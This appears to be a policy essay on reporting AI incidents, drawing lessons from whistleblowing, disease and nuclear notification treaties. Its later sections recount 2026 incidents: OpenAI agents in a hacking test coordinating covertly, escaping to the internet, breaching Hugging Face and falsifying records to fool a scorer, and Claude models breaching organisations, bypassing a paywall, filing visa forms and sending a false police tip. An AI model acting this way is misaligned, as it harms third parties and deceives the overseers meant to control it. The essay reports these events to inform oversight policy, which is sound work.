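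AI developers are more open to blame for their failures than airlines are for bird strikes, but governments could make those failures easier to recognise by specifying what to report. "Report any agent that connects to an outside computer without permission" is clearer than "report any worrying behaviour". A regulator that also receives reports from cloud providers and victims will not depend entirely on the developer.

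### Employees who go around the company

An employee can also report what the company has decided to keep secret. Suppose five people know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. If better protection raises each person's chance to 10%, that figure rises to about 41%. In the payoff example, this would be just enough to make a company report if it had a safe harbour, even with a penalty of only $1 million.

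Employees of AI companies may need more protection than the usual whistleblower laws provide. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees pointed out that those laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The laws may therefore not protect an employee who reports a near miss that broke no law.

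CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a secure line for employees to tell a government body when their company is breaking its stated commitments or threatening national security. The law would protect these employees from retaliation, and the government might also pay them, because speaking up can damage a career.

Some evidence from corporate fraud suggests that financial rewards encourage reporting. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed a larger share of frauds in health care than in other industries. Health-care employees can often claim part of what the government recovers from a company that cheated it. An AI near miss involves no stolen money to recover, so the payment would have to come from fines or a public fund, and someone would have to decide how much to pay for a warning.

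Whistleblowing can also make a company less safe. Managers who fear leaks may tell fewer people about an incident, including engineers who could help fix it. An employee may also know only part of what happened and report a problem the company has already dealt with. A confidential government line is better than a public post in both respects, because officials can ask the company for its logs before anyone draws conclusions.

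### Whether to make near-miss reports compulsory

A legal duty alone is least likely to work for near misses. Suppose reporting one would cost a company $2 million in lawsuits and embarrassment. If the company stayed silent, there would be a 2% chance of discovery, which would cost it the same $2 million plus any penalty for not reporting. That penalty would have to exceed $98 million before the company reported. If confidentiality and a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $50,000, a $1 million penalty would be enough, because the expected cost of silence would be $60,000. With no penalty, the expected cost of silence would be $40,000, and the company still wouldn't report.

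So even a small penalty can be useful once reporting is easy. Moran's bill combines the two, but cybersecurity law doesn't prove that this works for near misses. According to National Law Review, CISA's rule would cover only substantial incidents that "actually" jeopardise a system or its information, which excludes an attack that almost succeeded. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, defines near misses but makes reporting them voluntary for companies.

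Lawmakers have good reason for this caution. Companies block huge numbers of attempted attacks, so a broad duty to report could overwhelm officials with minor reports, and the same could happen with AI. But officials could manage reports on a short list of specific events, such as an agent leaving a sealed test environment or switching off its own monitoring. These events can leave a record in the logs, so an auditor could check whether the company had reported them, and the chance of discovery would be much higher than 2%.

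Other near misses are harder to define or verify. An engineer might notice that three teams ignore the same alarm because it usually goes off for no reason. No log entry marks this as a near miss, and the authorities will probably hear about it only if the engineer can mention it without getting anyone into trouble.

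## Do warnings between countries bring action in time?

A government can fine a company that hides an incident, demand its logs, or protect it from lawsuits if it reports, but nobody can do the same to a government. When a virus, a radioactive cloud or an AI agent crosses a border, the country where it started decides when to warn the others, and the others decide whether to act. Countries have written treaties to speed up both decisions, and the treaty on disease has been used far more than the others.

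### What the disease rules require

SARS, a dangerous lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization (WHO) until February 2003. It had no legal duty to do so, because the international rules then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The disease reached more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800 people. *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO's member states had requested, puts the economic losses from SARS at $60 billion. According to the report, SARS also brought a decade of negotiations over new rules to a rapid end.

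Those rules, the International Health Regulations of 2005, took effect in 2007 and bind almost every country. Suppose doctors in a provincial town see a dozen cases of a pneumonia they do not recognise. Local officials must pass urgent events like this to the national government immediately, and it has 48 hours to assess them. It must then notify the WHO within 24 hours if the outbreak meets at least two of four conditions:

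- it has a serious effect on public health;
- it is unusual or unexpected;
- it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries;
- it carries a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

The last condition is also the main reason a government might prefer to say nothing. The rules therefore also let the WHO follow up news reports and tips from other countries, and ask the government to confirm them.

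The strongest warning the WHO can issue is a "public health emergency of international concern". Its director-general declares one after hearing from a committee of outside experts and the affected country. The declaration comes with recommendations, which governments are free to ignore.

### From the first cases to the "lost month"

COVID-19 has been the hardest test of these rules. Most of the dates below come from the Panel's chronology, but the 27 December entry comes from a Chinese government white paper summarised in *Influence of Strategic Crisis Communication on Public Perceptions during Public Health Crises*.

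| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-December 2019 | Wuhan hospitals admit the first patients in a group who later test positive for COVID-19 |
| 27 December | A hospital reports unexplained pneumonia to a district disease-control centre |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends urgent notices to hospitals |
| 31 December | The WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
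| 5 January | The WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A genome sequence becomes public |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |

The WHO heard about the outbreak from three sources a day after Wuhan's hospitals received urgent notices. Taiwan's disease-control centre had seen media reports and asked the WHO for more information, an online monitoring service had published a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and the WHO's office in China had noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan. None of these was a formal notification from the national government, which gave its first briefing on 3 January, after the WHO had asked for information.

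More useful facts took longer to arrive. Laboratories abroad needed the genome to design tests, but nine days passed between the first near-complete sequence and publication. At the end of December there were signs that the virus was probably spreading between people, but China did not publicly confirm this for another three weeks. In the meantime, the WHO told countries that such spread was possible. The Independent Panel thinks the WHO should have told them to assume it was happening, since new respiratory viruses of this type tend to spread between people.

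The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria by then, which would make the declaration about eight days late. When the WHO declared an emergency, there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China, and the committee said countries could still stop the virus if they acted strongly.

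Most governments did not act on the COVID-19 warning in time. The Panel calls February 2020 "a lost month" because many governments waited until March, when the virus was already spreading at home or their hospitals were filling up. According to the Panel, governments did not understand how serious the threat was or what to do about it, and while they were unsure, waiting seemed to have less serious consequences than acting. The Panel admits that it had the benefit of hindsight.

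There were two separate delays. The WHO declared an emergency 30 days after it first learned of the outbreak, then took another 41 days to call it a pandemic, which seems to have been what many governments were waiting for. Faster reporting would have shortened only the first delay. Even if the declaration had come sooner, governments that watched without acting in February might well have done the same in January.

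Some countries acted much faster. South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam were among those that tried to stop the virus completely, and the Panel notes that the governments SARS had hit hardest had since built clear chains of command for outbreaks. These countries differ from slower ones in many other ways, so their experience with SARS may not explain their speed. But formal preparedness rankings were a worse guide, and did not predict which countries would cope well. The United States, for example, had the highest overall score on the Global Health Security Index, which ranked countries by how ready they were for an epidemic.

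### What an earlier week might have saved

*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much difference the timing of action made. It used a computer model of 340 Chinese cities that divided each city's people into those who could catch the virus, those incubating it, those who could pass it on, and those who had recovered or gone into isolation. Location data from phones showed how people moved between cities. The model included China's three main kinds of measures: limits on travel between cities, faster detection and isolation of cases, and less contact between people. Lai and colleagues then ran the model with the measures starting earlier or later.

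| When the measures began | Estimated cases in mainland China by 29 February |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer |
| When they actually began | About 114,000 |
| One week later | 3 times as many |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many |

These figures are roughly what steady exponential growth would produce. If starting a week earlier leaves 34% of the cases, then cases were doubling about every four and a half days, and starting two weeks earlier should leave 0.34², or about 12%, close to the model's 14%. At that rate, starting one day earlier would have prevented about 14% of the cases, which is a good argument for setting deadlines in hours.

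The results depend on some strong assumptions. The model's figures for how the virus spreads came from symptomatic patients early in the Wuhan outbreak, so it may have missed many mild infections. Travel data from 2014 and 2015 represented a normal year. Lai and colleagues could not rule out that something else, such as the weather, contributed to the fall in cases. For measures introduced one week earlier, the middle half of the model's runs gave reductions between 50% and 82%, but that range does not account for possible errors in the model itself.

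The study also estimates the value of earlier action, though people sometimes read it as an estimate of the value of earlier warning. Three weeks before the Wuhan lockdown was 2 January, when the WHO had known about the outbreak for two days and Chinese officials were about to describe 44 cases to it. Probably no government would close a city of 11 million people over 44 cases of pneumonia. A lockdown one week earlier is more realistic, but it would still have come before the confirmation of 20 January. The study covers only mainland China, so it does not estimate how many cases a faster response elsewhere would have prevented.

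### Seven days, one day, seven days

In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and several colleagues proposed a target called "7-1-7", which covers action as well as notice. A country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible public health authorities within one day, and complete a list of early responses within another seven days. These include starting an investigation, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and telling the public what to do. The one-day notice goes to the country's own authorities, so the target complements the duty to tell the WHO.

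A generous count for Wuhan starts from the first hospital admissions on 16 December. The target would then have required detection by 23 December, notice by the 24th and a full early response by the 31st, the day the WHO first heard of the outbreak.

Bochner and colleagues tested the target in 2023 on 41 past outbreaks and other health emergencies in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials detected the emergency in time in 54% of cases, notified the authorities in time in 71% and completed the early response in time in 49%. They did all three in time in only 27%. If the steps were independent, that figure would be about 19%, so a country that did one step well may have been more likely to do the others well, though 41 events are too few to be sure.

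Notice met its target more often than any other step. Most obstacles to detection were in clinics and hospitals, where staff did not recognise an unusual disease or could not test for it. The study looked back at old records and did not compare outbreaks that met the target with similar ones that missed it, so it can't show how many lives the target saves. Its main use is to show officials which step to fix.

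*Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's capacity to detect an outbreak from its willingness to report it. Both affect how quickly the world hears of the outbreak. Money and training can improve capacity, but willingness depends a good deal on how other countries treat a state that reports.

### What South Africa got for reporting Omicron

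Scientists in Botswana and South Africa found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus in November 2021. South Africa told the WHO on 24 November and announced the discovery the next day. The WHO named the variant Omicron on the 26th. By then Britain, the European Union and the United States had announced restrictions on travel from southern Africa.

This was an unusually fast warning from a country with excellent laboratories, and its tourist industry lost much of the summer season as a result. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for being good at finding variants. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant, so the countries that found it and faced bans were not the only ones that had it.

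There is a case for the bans, because even a partial ban can delay an epidemic. Suppose infections double every three days and a ban stops nine out of ten infected travellers. The epidemic then starts from a tenth as many cases and takes about ten days longer to reach any given size, which is enough time to give many people booster vaccinations. But the ban achieves this only if nearly all infected travellers come from the banned countries, which was clearly false once the Netherlands had cases.

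The health regulations were meant to prevent this kind of punishment. According to *Canada's response to international travel during COVID-19 pandemic*, emergency measures should not include unwarranted travel and trade restrictions that harm the economies of countries that report threats. But 174 countries, territories and areas had restrictions in place by 23 March 2020. Scholars still disagree about whether closing borders indiscriminately broke the rules. A country that goes further than the WHO recommends is supposed to give its scientific reasons, but it faces no penalty if those reasons are poor.

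A government can give companies a safe harbour for reporting, but it can't get one for itself, because every other country controls its own borders. The closest equivalent would probably be compensation, such as a fund that paid part of a country's losses when its early report led to travel bans. Without something like that, the next government to find a dangerous variant has good reason to delay its report by running more tests.

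### The rules since 2025

The Panel concluded that the regulations "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the Panel proposed overhauling the emergency alert rules and creating a new pandemic convention. It also wanted the WHO to be able to publish outbreak information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice.

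WHO members agreed on amendments to the International Health Regulations in June 2024, which took effect in September 2025. The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Each country must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the rules, and a committee of member states will help countries carry them out. But governments did not give the WHO a general power to publish or investigate without their consent.

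In 2020, governments ignored the declaration of an emergency but reacted to the word "pandemic". The higher alarm is a response to that, but it could also make things worse by giving governments an excuse to wait for it.

The WHO's members adopted a separate pandemic agreement in May 2025, which deals mostly with prevention, research and fair access to vaccines and medicines. They postponed an annex on how countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens and the resulting benefits, and the agreement could not open for signature without it. The agreement also states that the WHO gains no authority to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination, so governments would keep the freedom to choose their own response, which they used badly in February 2020.

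The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, and its withdrawal from the WHO took effect in January 2026. American officials can still read the WHO's public notices, but the country has given up its vote on the rules. The arrangements for warning other countries about an outbreak that starts in the United States are now much weaker.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The authorities began evacuating the nearby town of Pripyat the following afternoon but told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Staff first suspected a leak at their own plant. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation, and that evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences, almost three days after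 the explosion.

The delay mattered because one simple protection, iodine tablets, works best just before exposure or within hours of it. The tablets stop the thyroid gland from absorbing radioactive iodine. Poland began giving iodine to more than ten million children on 29 April. If the Soviet Union had warned Poland on 26 April, the children could have taken it before the cloud arrived.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect in October 1986. If an accident is likely to send a significant amount of radiation across a border, a country must "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the accident's time, place and nature. It must then supply the information that others need to protect themselves, such as the probable cause, the size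 of the release, the weather and monitoring results.

The convention requires countries to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours. The country where the accident happened judges whether the release could matter to other countries. The convention doesn't cover near misses or accidents whose effects stay within one country, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. No inspector checks whether a country told the truth, and there is no penalty if it didn't. A separate voluntary system, run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, collects lessons from less serious faults, much as the American plants do among themselves.

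In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. No country reported a release. Masson and colleagues pooled the measurements in 2019 and concluded that the most likely source was in the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied being the source. The amounts over Europe were too small to threaten anyone's health, so even a country that knew it was responsible could have argued that the convention did not apply.

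Still, everyone found out that something had happened, as they had in 1986. Neighbouring countries can easily measure radioactivity without permission, so a government gains less by keeping quiet. The WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak in a somewhat similar way, from public notices and news reports. In both fields the treaty works better because people outside the country are also looking for signs of an incident.

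### The channel between the United States and China

AI has nothing like either treaty, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, have agreed to build a small part of one. At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" ("SI" is its preferred term for AI). China's State Council confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that China's uses "AI" instead of "SI". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due by November according to the American statement, and in November according to the Chinese one.

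Before the summit, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi Jinping's statement at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. At the summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

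InfoCom, a Greek technology publication, pointed out that the announcement of the channel gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what either side would have to disclose.

In a November speech, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious AI incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that the two sides planned to continue this work in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

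When Xi met Trump, he called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump came home and announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that there were no details of what they would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent described a more definite agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, while alleging that Chinese models had taken part in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By the end of November, there was no public sign that either country had used the incident channel or that they had held a formal session of the dialogue.

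### What a call would have to contain

Several specialists suggested possible answers to the missing details in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more calls, and earlier ones, but Chan's would be easier for two governments that distrust each other to accept.

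Triolo also points out that each government first needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report serious incidents. This is probably the biggest practical obstacle. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The company takes 20 days to notice and three more to tell a state agency. The agency takes four days to tell Washington, which takes another three to assess the report and call Beijing, so the warning arrives 30 days after the break-in. A hotline that cut the last step to an hour would save about three days, while noticing the break-in after five days would save 15. If the incident fell below the reporting threshold in state law, there might be no call at all. Distrust between governments is not the only cause of delay, since OpenAI was late to notify Australia even though the United States and Australia are close allies.

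The call would also have to be believable. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The hospital could not tell them apart at first. If Washington says that an agent acted by itself, Beijing has to consider that a government would say the same after a failed spying operation. The developer's logs could show whether the claim is true, but they might also reveal how capable the model is and how it works.

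*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Jeffrey Ding, examines cases in which the United States did or did not help the Soviet Union, Russia and China with nuclear safety. Simple ideas passed between rivals fairly easily, but more complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing something sensitive. By that reasoning, a government would find it much easier to tell a rival that one of its own AI agents may be in the rival's hospital network, and how to find it, than to explain why the agent went there.

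Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. New American limits on remote access to advanced chips, issued three days before the Shenzhen meeting, probably made further agreement harder. But a warning channel does not require either side to slow down or share its technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline open for decades while building thousands of nuclear weapons.

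### Notice to more than two countries

A call between Washington and Beijing would not help a hospital in Brazil, so some proposals include more countries. In September 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called for wider emergency preparedness agreements. Under these, national AI safety authorities would cooperate on incident reporting, emergency plans and "tripwires", or signs of danger agreed in advance. Other proposals go further and call for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA.

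Hatz's review gives some reasons for starting small. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, according to one work she reviews. The 1986 convention required much less, and governments wrote and adopted it within five months of the Chernobyl accident. Several of the historians in her review think a new technology or a shock opens a brief period in which countries will consider agreements they would normally reject. The incidents of 2026 may have opened such a period for AI.

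An AI convention as modest as the nuclear one might require a government to notify any country whose systems an AI agent had entered, and to say when it happened, which systems the agent reached and what traces to look for. Those details would let the affected countries start repairs without revealing how to build the model. A fixed deadline would be better than the nuclear convention's "forthwith", and the AI convention could also cover agents that only passed through a country's servers.

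A reporting agreement for AI would have a weakness that the nuclear convention does not, because countries may be less able to detect incidents that others fail to report. Sweden discovered Chernobyl with instruments that were already running and that Moscow did not control. An agent that enters a foreign network may leave traces only in that network's own logs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify their traces. Countries would therefore need to get much better at detecting such break-ins themselves, even if their neighbours had promised to report them.

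## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed that AI agents had broken into its systems and told the public before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Few of the other organisations that agents reached that year detected anything so quickly. Several learned of an incident only when the agents' developer told them, in some cases months later.

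### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They exchanged messages through a shared server that supplied software, found a way onto the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

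Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and published a notice on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research network. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in, and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI thus discovered its role by contacting the victim about what looked like a separate problem, a detail the programmer Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

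OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, and OpenAI (2026) made the connection public on 21 July. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its agents were responsible, and less than a day after that to tell the victim. A legal deadline could hardly have made that notice faster. But according to its technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI had already received several warnings about similar behaviour.

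| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's existence in early July |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
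| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server | They took the server offline, tightened access and let the tests resume on 7 July |

The first of these warnings came more than six weeks before the break-in. As with Bert Dunn's warning at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, people inside OpenAI knew something important that did not reach those who could have acted on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

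OpenAI's agents had exploited a flaw in JFrog's server software, and on 6 July OpenAI followed good cybersecurity practice by reporting it to JFrog. Two days later, agents began getting out through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI had fixed the first flaw but had not addressed how its agents were working together to find flaws.

### What outsiders could and could not establish

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

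The researchers also questioned OpenAI's July statement that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up their main message board. It found that they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. As METR understands it, OpenAI was using no such check. If METR is right, hiding the solutions more carefully would not have removed the agents' reason to attack. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still described the agents as looking for solutions online.

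Anthropic also had to revise its first explanation of a set of incidents. In July it described break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more thorough study, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. It wrote that it had been trying to disclose quickly and should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said. This is good evidence for requiring a brief factual notice first and an account of the causes later.

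METR's findings have limits. More than 7% of the agent records it examined contained falsified commands, though all the examples it found were small experiments and easy to spot. There was far too much material for three people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that their analysis was misleading.

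OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and METR saw only one agent's record from before OpenAI replaced the compromised server on 6 July. The investigation did not cover the training incidents in May, the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own network, or the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. METR therefore could not judge whether OpenAI should have acted sooner or whether its fixes would work.

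Leaving out May was especially unfortunate. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack had been trained while agents had access to an unintended message board and the internet. That training may have taught the model to cooperate and cheat in this way, but the outside researchers could not check. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs encouraged an agent's misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

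OpenAI was also generous in some respects. When the researchers complained that their data were incomplete, it invited them back and gave them a broader set. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

METR also admits that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB avoids this problem because it can investigate a crash without an airline's invitation.

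### How long the delays were

The table covers the main cases. Dates are for 2026 unless the text below says otherwise, and a dash stands for a missing detail.

| Case and developer | Event | Developer noticed | Affected party told | Public told | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | January | August | — | September | Anthropic |
| Three organisations breached (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
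| US visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | — | 10 September | — | — |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

The Philadelphia case is the clearest example of delay in both detecting and reporting an incident. During an automated test on randomly selected websites, a Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a site that collects information for the police. A spam filter caught it before it reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* quotes the police department as calling the delay "unacceptable".

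Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police, or 81 days in all. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have reduced the total to 75 days. Noticing the tip in half the time would have reduced it to 45. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) makes a similar point, that the case involves several clocks. A legal deadline that runs only from discovery can leave most of the delay in place.

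The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for longer. They happened during hacking tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest activity to April, so it went undetected for at least 85 days. Anthropic notified the victims three days after finding the incidents. It reached two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything.

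Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed a set of records. Staff found them in August because they were collecting material for METR, an outside group that was preparing to investigate. The records revealed another incident, the January break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant and found no other case as serious.

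The figures from the first search also give a rough incident rate, which is rarely available for AI. Claude attacked real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The missed records show that this count was incomplete. The rate also covers only hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, so it cannot be used to estimate how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary work. Rep. Casar's office (2026) had asked Anthropic more broadly how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. In September, Casar complained that the company had not answered the question or released the logs he wanted.

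The length of the delay is unclear for the visa forms because sources disagree on when they were submitted. A Claude model that could not open a practice version of a government form found the real website and submitted the form there. The State Department counted 20 applications, all incomplete, and processed none, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. Hoefer and HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* date the forms to May and August 2026. But PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts 19 of them in August 2025, which would mean most went undetected for more than a year.

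OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare portal incident 84 days after it happened. The delay alone does not show whether the company was slow to notice the incident, which better monitoring would fix, or slow to report it, which a deadline would fix.

### When others control the publicity

Outside researchers exposed one OpenAI incident that the company had not made public. On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software developers' wiki, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's edit history. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers could investigate the incident because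 the agents had written on a public website, but they could not have found a private break-in the same way.

Victims may also prefer to keep quiet. During an internal statistics project at Anthropic, a Claude model bypassed a paywall to collect vote totals from the state of Georgia. It did not touch the voter registration system or change any votes. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data* reports that Anthropic told the state and the White House about three weeks before the public learned which state was involved. According to one person cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Bypassed Georgia Vote Data Paywall Without Human Authorisation*, federal officials urged Georgia to disclose the incident sooner, but the state did not.

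Anthropic had described the case in its report of 9 October without naming Georgia. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company withheld the organisations' names at the request of some of them. Withholding a name is reasonable when publishing it would embarrass a victim or show attackers where to look. But a public body that can veto being named may also hide its weak security from the people it serves.

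### What the law required

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. Three of the four categories of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the breach caused none of these.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category arguably applied. The agents had experimented with falsifying their records, and the exception for tests might not have covered this because ExploitGym was built to measure hacking rather than to provoke deception. But the falsification was small, and the agents meant it to fool a scorer. METR published its evidence of falsified records 37 days after OpenAI discovered its role in the breach. If the law had applied, OpenAI's report would have been due 15 days after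 that discovery.

New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would not have changed the answer. The false tip, the visa forms and the Georgia data fit California's definition even less.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, whose threshold is generally lower, but as GovAI notes, the EU rules did not require an independent investigation.

More general US laws did not fill the gap. The rule on telling investors about cyberattacks applies to listed companies, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed. One of Anthropic's models had obtained several hundred rows of data from an organisation's database. State laws can require a company to warn people whose personal data has leaked, but the company cannot do so if it has not noticed the break-in. CNA adds that the FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their AI, for example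 by concealing known weaknesses. That may deter false statements, but it does not create a general duty to report incidents.

No US law specifically required OpenAI to let in outside researchers or Anthropic to search its old records, and neither company had to warn its competitors. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these. He wants legislators to expand the laws.

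### What the proposed rules would have changed

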